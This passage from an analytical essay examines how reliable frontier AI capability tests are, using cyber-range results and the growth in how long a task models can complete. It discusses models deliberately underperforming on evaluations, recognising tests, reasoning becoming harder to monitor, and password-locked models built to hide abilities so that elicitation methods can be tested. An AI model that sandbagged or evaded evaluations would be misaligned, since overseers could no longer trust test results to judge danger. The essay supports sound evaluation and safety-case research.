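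Sol was a control in this experiment, so nobody had relied on its failure to justify a release. But if OpenAI had run the test in July, it could have truthfully reported that its new flagship model failed every time. That report would still be accurate about Sol, but within months it would have become worthless as evidence that the company's models cannot compromise a well-protected network.

Some safety policies rely on one model's test results to judge later models. The external reviewers point out that in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the dangerous level. That is reasonable if the threshold is far enough below the dangerous level, but how far is enough depends on how fast models improve.

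Estimates of that speed have gone out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute measures the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for 80% reliability, with each model limited to 2.5 million tokens (units of text). This change raised the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the institute's projections.

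Tests, like results, can become outdated. Zero Energy took five months to build, and both Astra models beat it the first time the institute tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two models still differ in the time and cost they need to beat it, but the institute will need a harder network to find the limits of later models.

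### Can a test be scored without judging the model?

Evidence status is meant to be independent of the claim, and part of it can be when the evidence is a test of a frontier model. An assessor can check that the report describes the harness and tools, states how many attempts the model had, and includes complete logs, without judging whether the model is dangerous.

The difficulty is validity. A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers brought out its full ability and it did not underperform. The safety case has to support both of these claims too. A braking test also depends on conditions, such as accurate instruments and representative roads, but brakes don't react to the purpose of the test.

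Suppose an assessor gives ten capability reports a good evidence status because the work was careful and the records complete. Someone later discovers that the model had been underperforming on tests. If evidence status includes validity, the assessor has to lower all ten scores, because they were never independent of claims about the model or of one another. If evidence status covers only the quality of the records, the scores stay the same, but a reader could mistake them for ten good reasons to believe the claim.

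The second convention is better as long as the safety case also states the hidden condition as a claim, such as "The model performed as well as it could on these tests." An assessor should score the support for that claim and limit the support for the inability claim accordingly. After the discovery, the assessor changes one score and can trace every conclusion that depends on it.

Waymo's two support scores suit the part of this claim about the testers, who can follow a written elicitation procedure covering the harness, the amount of computing and any training before the test. But no record of the testers' work can establish that the model performed as well as it could.

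The evidence also risks becoming circular. A developer might support the claim about effort with another behavioural test in which the model shows no sign of underperforming, but if the model could recognise the capability tests, it might recognise that one too. The developer might instead read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. That works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, which a training mistake like the one with Google's penalty can undermine. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make oversight possible, including visible reasoning, are generally weakening.

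Underperformance is a much smaller problem when a model succeeds. Zero Energy provides sound evidence of the Astra models' abilities even if nobody knows whether they were trying their hardest, because holding back could only have made the results worse. An assessor still has to check the test for faults such as leaked answers and the head start, but can do so without determining what the model intended.

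### What would make the tests more reliable?

Replication by outsiders is the most familiar remedy. Waymo bases its comparison on crash reports that it must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. For AI models, the AI Security Institute and Irregular used different tests and both found a large improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges and 39% of Hard ones. Agreement between separate testers makes it less likely that one unusual task caused the result.

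Neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, but GPT-6 Astra beat the institute's hardest network in every completed run. Someone who read only Irregular's results might think GPT-6 Astra had more obvious limits than someone who read only the institute's would.

Outside testers are most useful when they try different ways to bring out an ability. If they repeat the developer's test with the same harness, they will repeat any weakness in it. Independence alone also doesn't solve the problem of underperformance, since a model could do badly for both the developer and the outside testers.

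Dangerous tests can be hard to replicate safely. After the incident involving real people, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October 2026, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during the tests. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The new controls are sensible but may make some tests less realistic, so testers have to decide how much realism to give up for safety.

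Tests on models with known hidden abilities address underperformance more directly. Researchers can train a model to perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They can then ask a separate team to recover the ability without the password. If the team fails, its methods aren't good enough to support an inability claim about a model whose abilities are unknown.

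The researchers can use the rule for road miles to estimate how many such models they would need. If they recover the ability in all of 20 independent trials, the chance that their methods miss a hidden ability could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Using 0.14 as the probability that a capable model fails gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.8, which raises even odds to 87% confidence. To support the original figure of 0.05, they would need 59 successes in a row, which is demanding but far more realistic than waiting for catastrophes.

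The trials also need models that lack the ability. Some elicitation methods train a model on the task, and a team might mistake teaching a new ability for uncovering an old one. A larger uncertainty is whether the planted examples resemble the real problem. A model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that learned to underperform in another way. Testers may also struggle to draw out abilities that exceed their own, because they can't show the model what success looks like. The 59 successes would therefore be evidence only about hidden abilities similar to those in the trials.

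New models and tools should already cause a claim to lapse, but a developer may miss a change outside the company, such as the release of a better harness. If the claim also has an expiry date, someone has to review it anyway. The time until expiry should depend on how far the model was from the danger level. If the model would become dangerous once it could complete tasks four times as long, task length would have to double twice. That would take 16 months at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, but just over nine at the February 2026 rate.

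A cautious developer would choose a much shorter period, since even the faster estimate proved too slow. When the period ended, it would also have to repeat the elicitation work, because running the old test with the old harness would mostly confirm the old result. From then until it had repeated that work, it should not use the model's earlier failure as evidence of inability.
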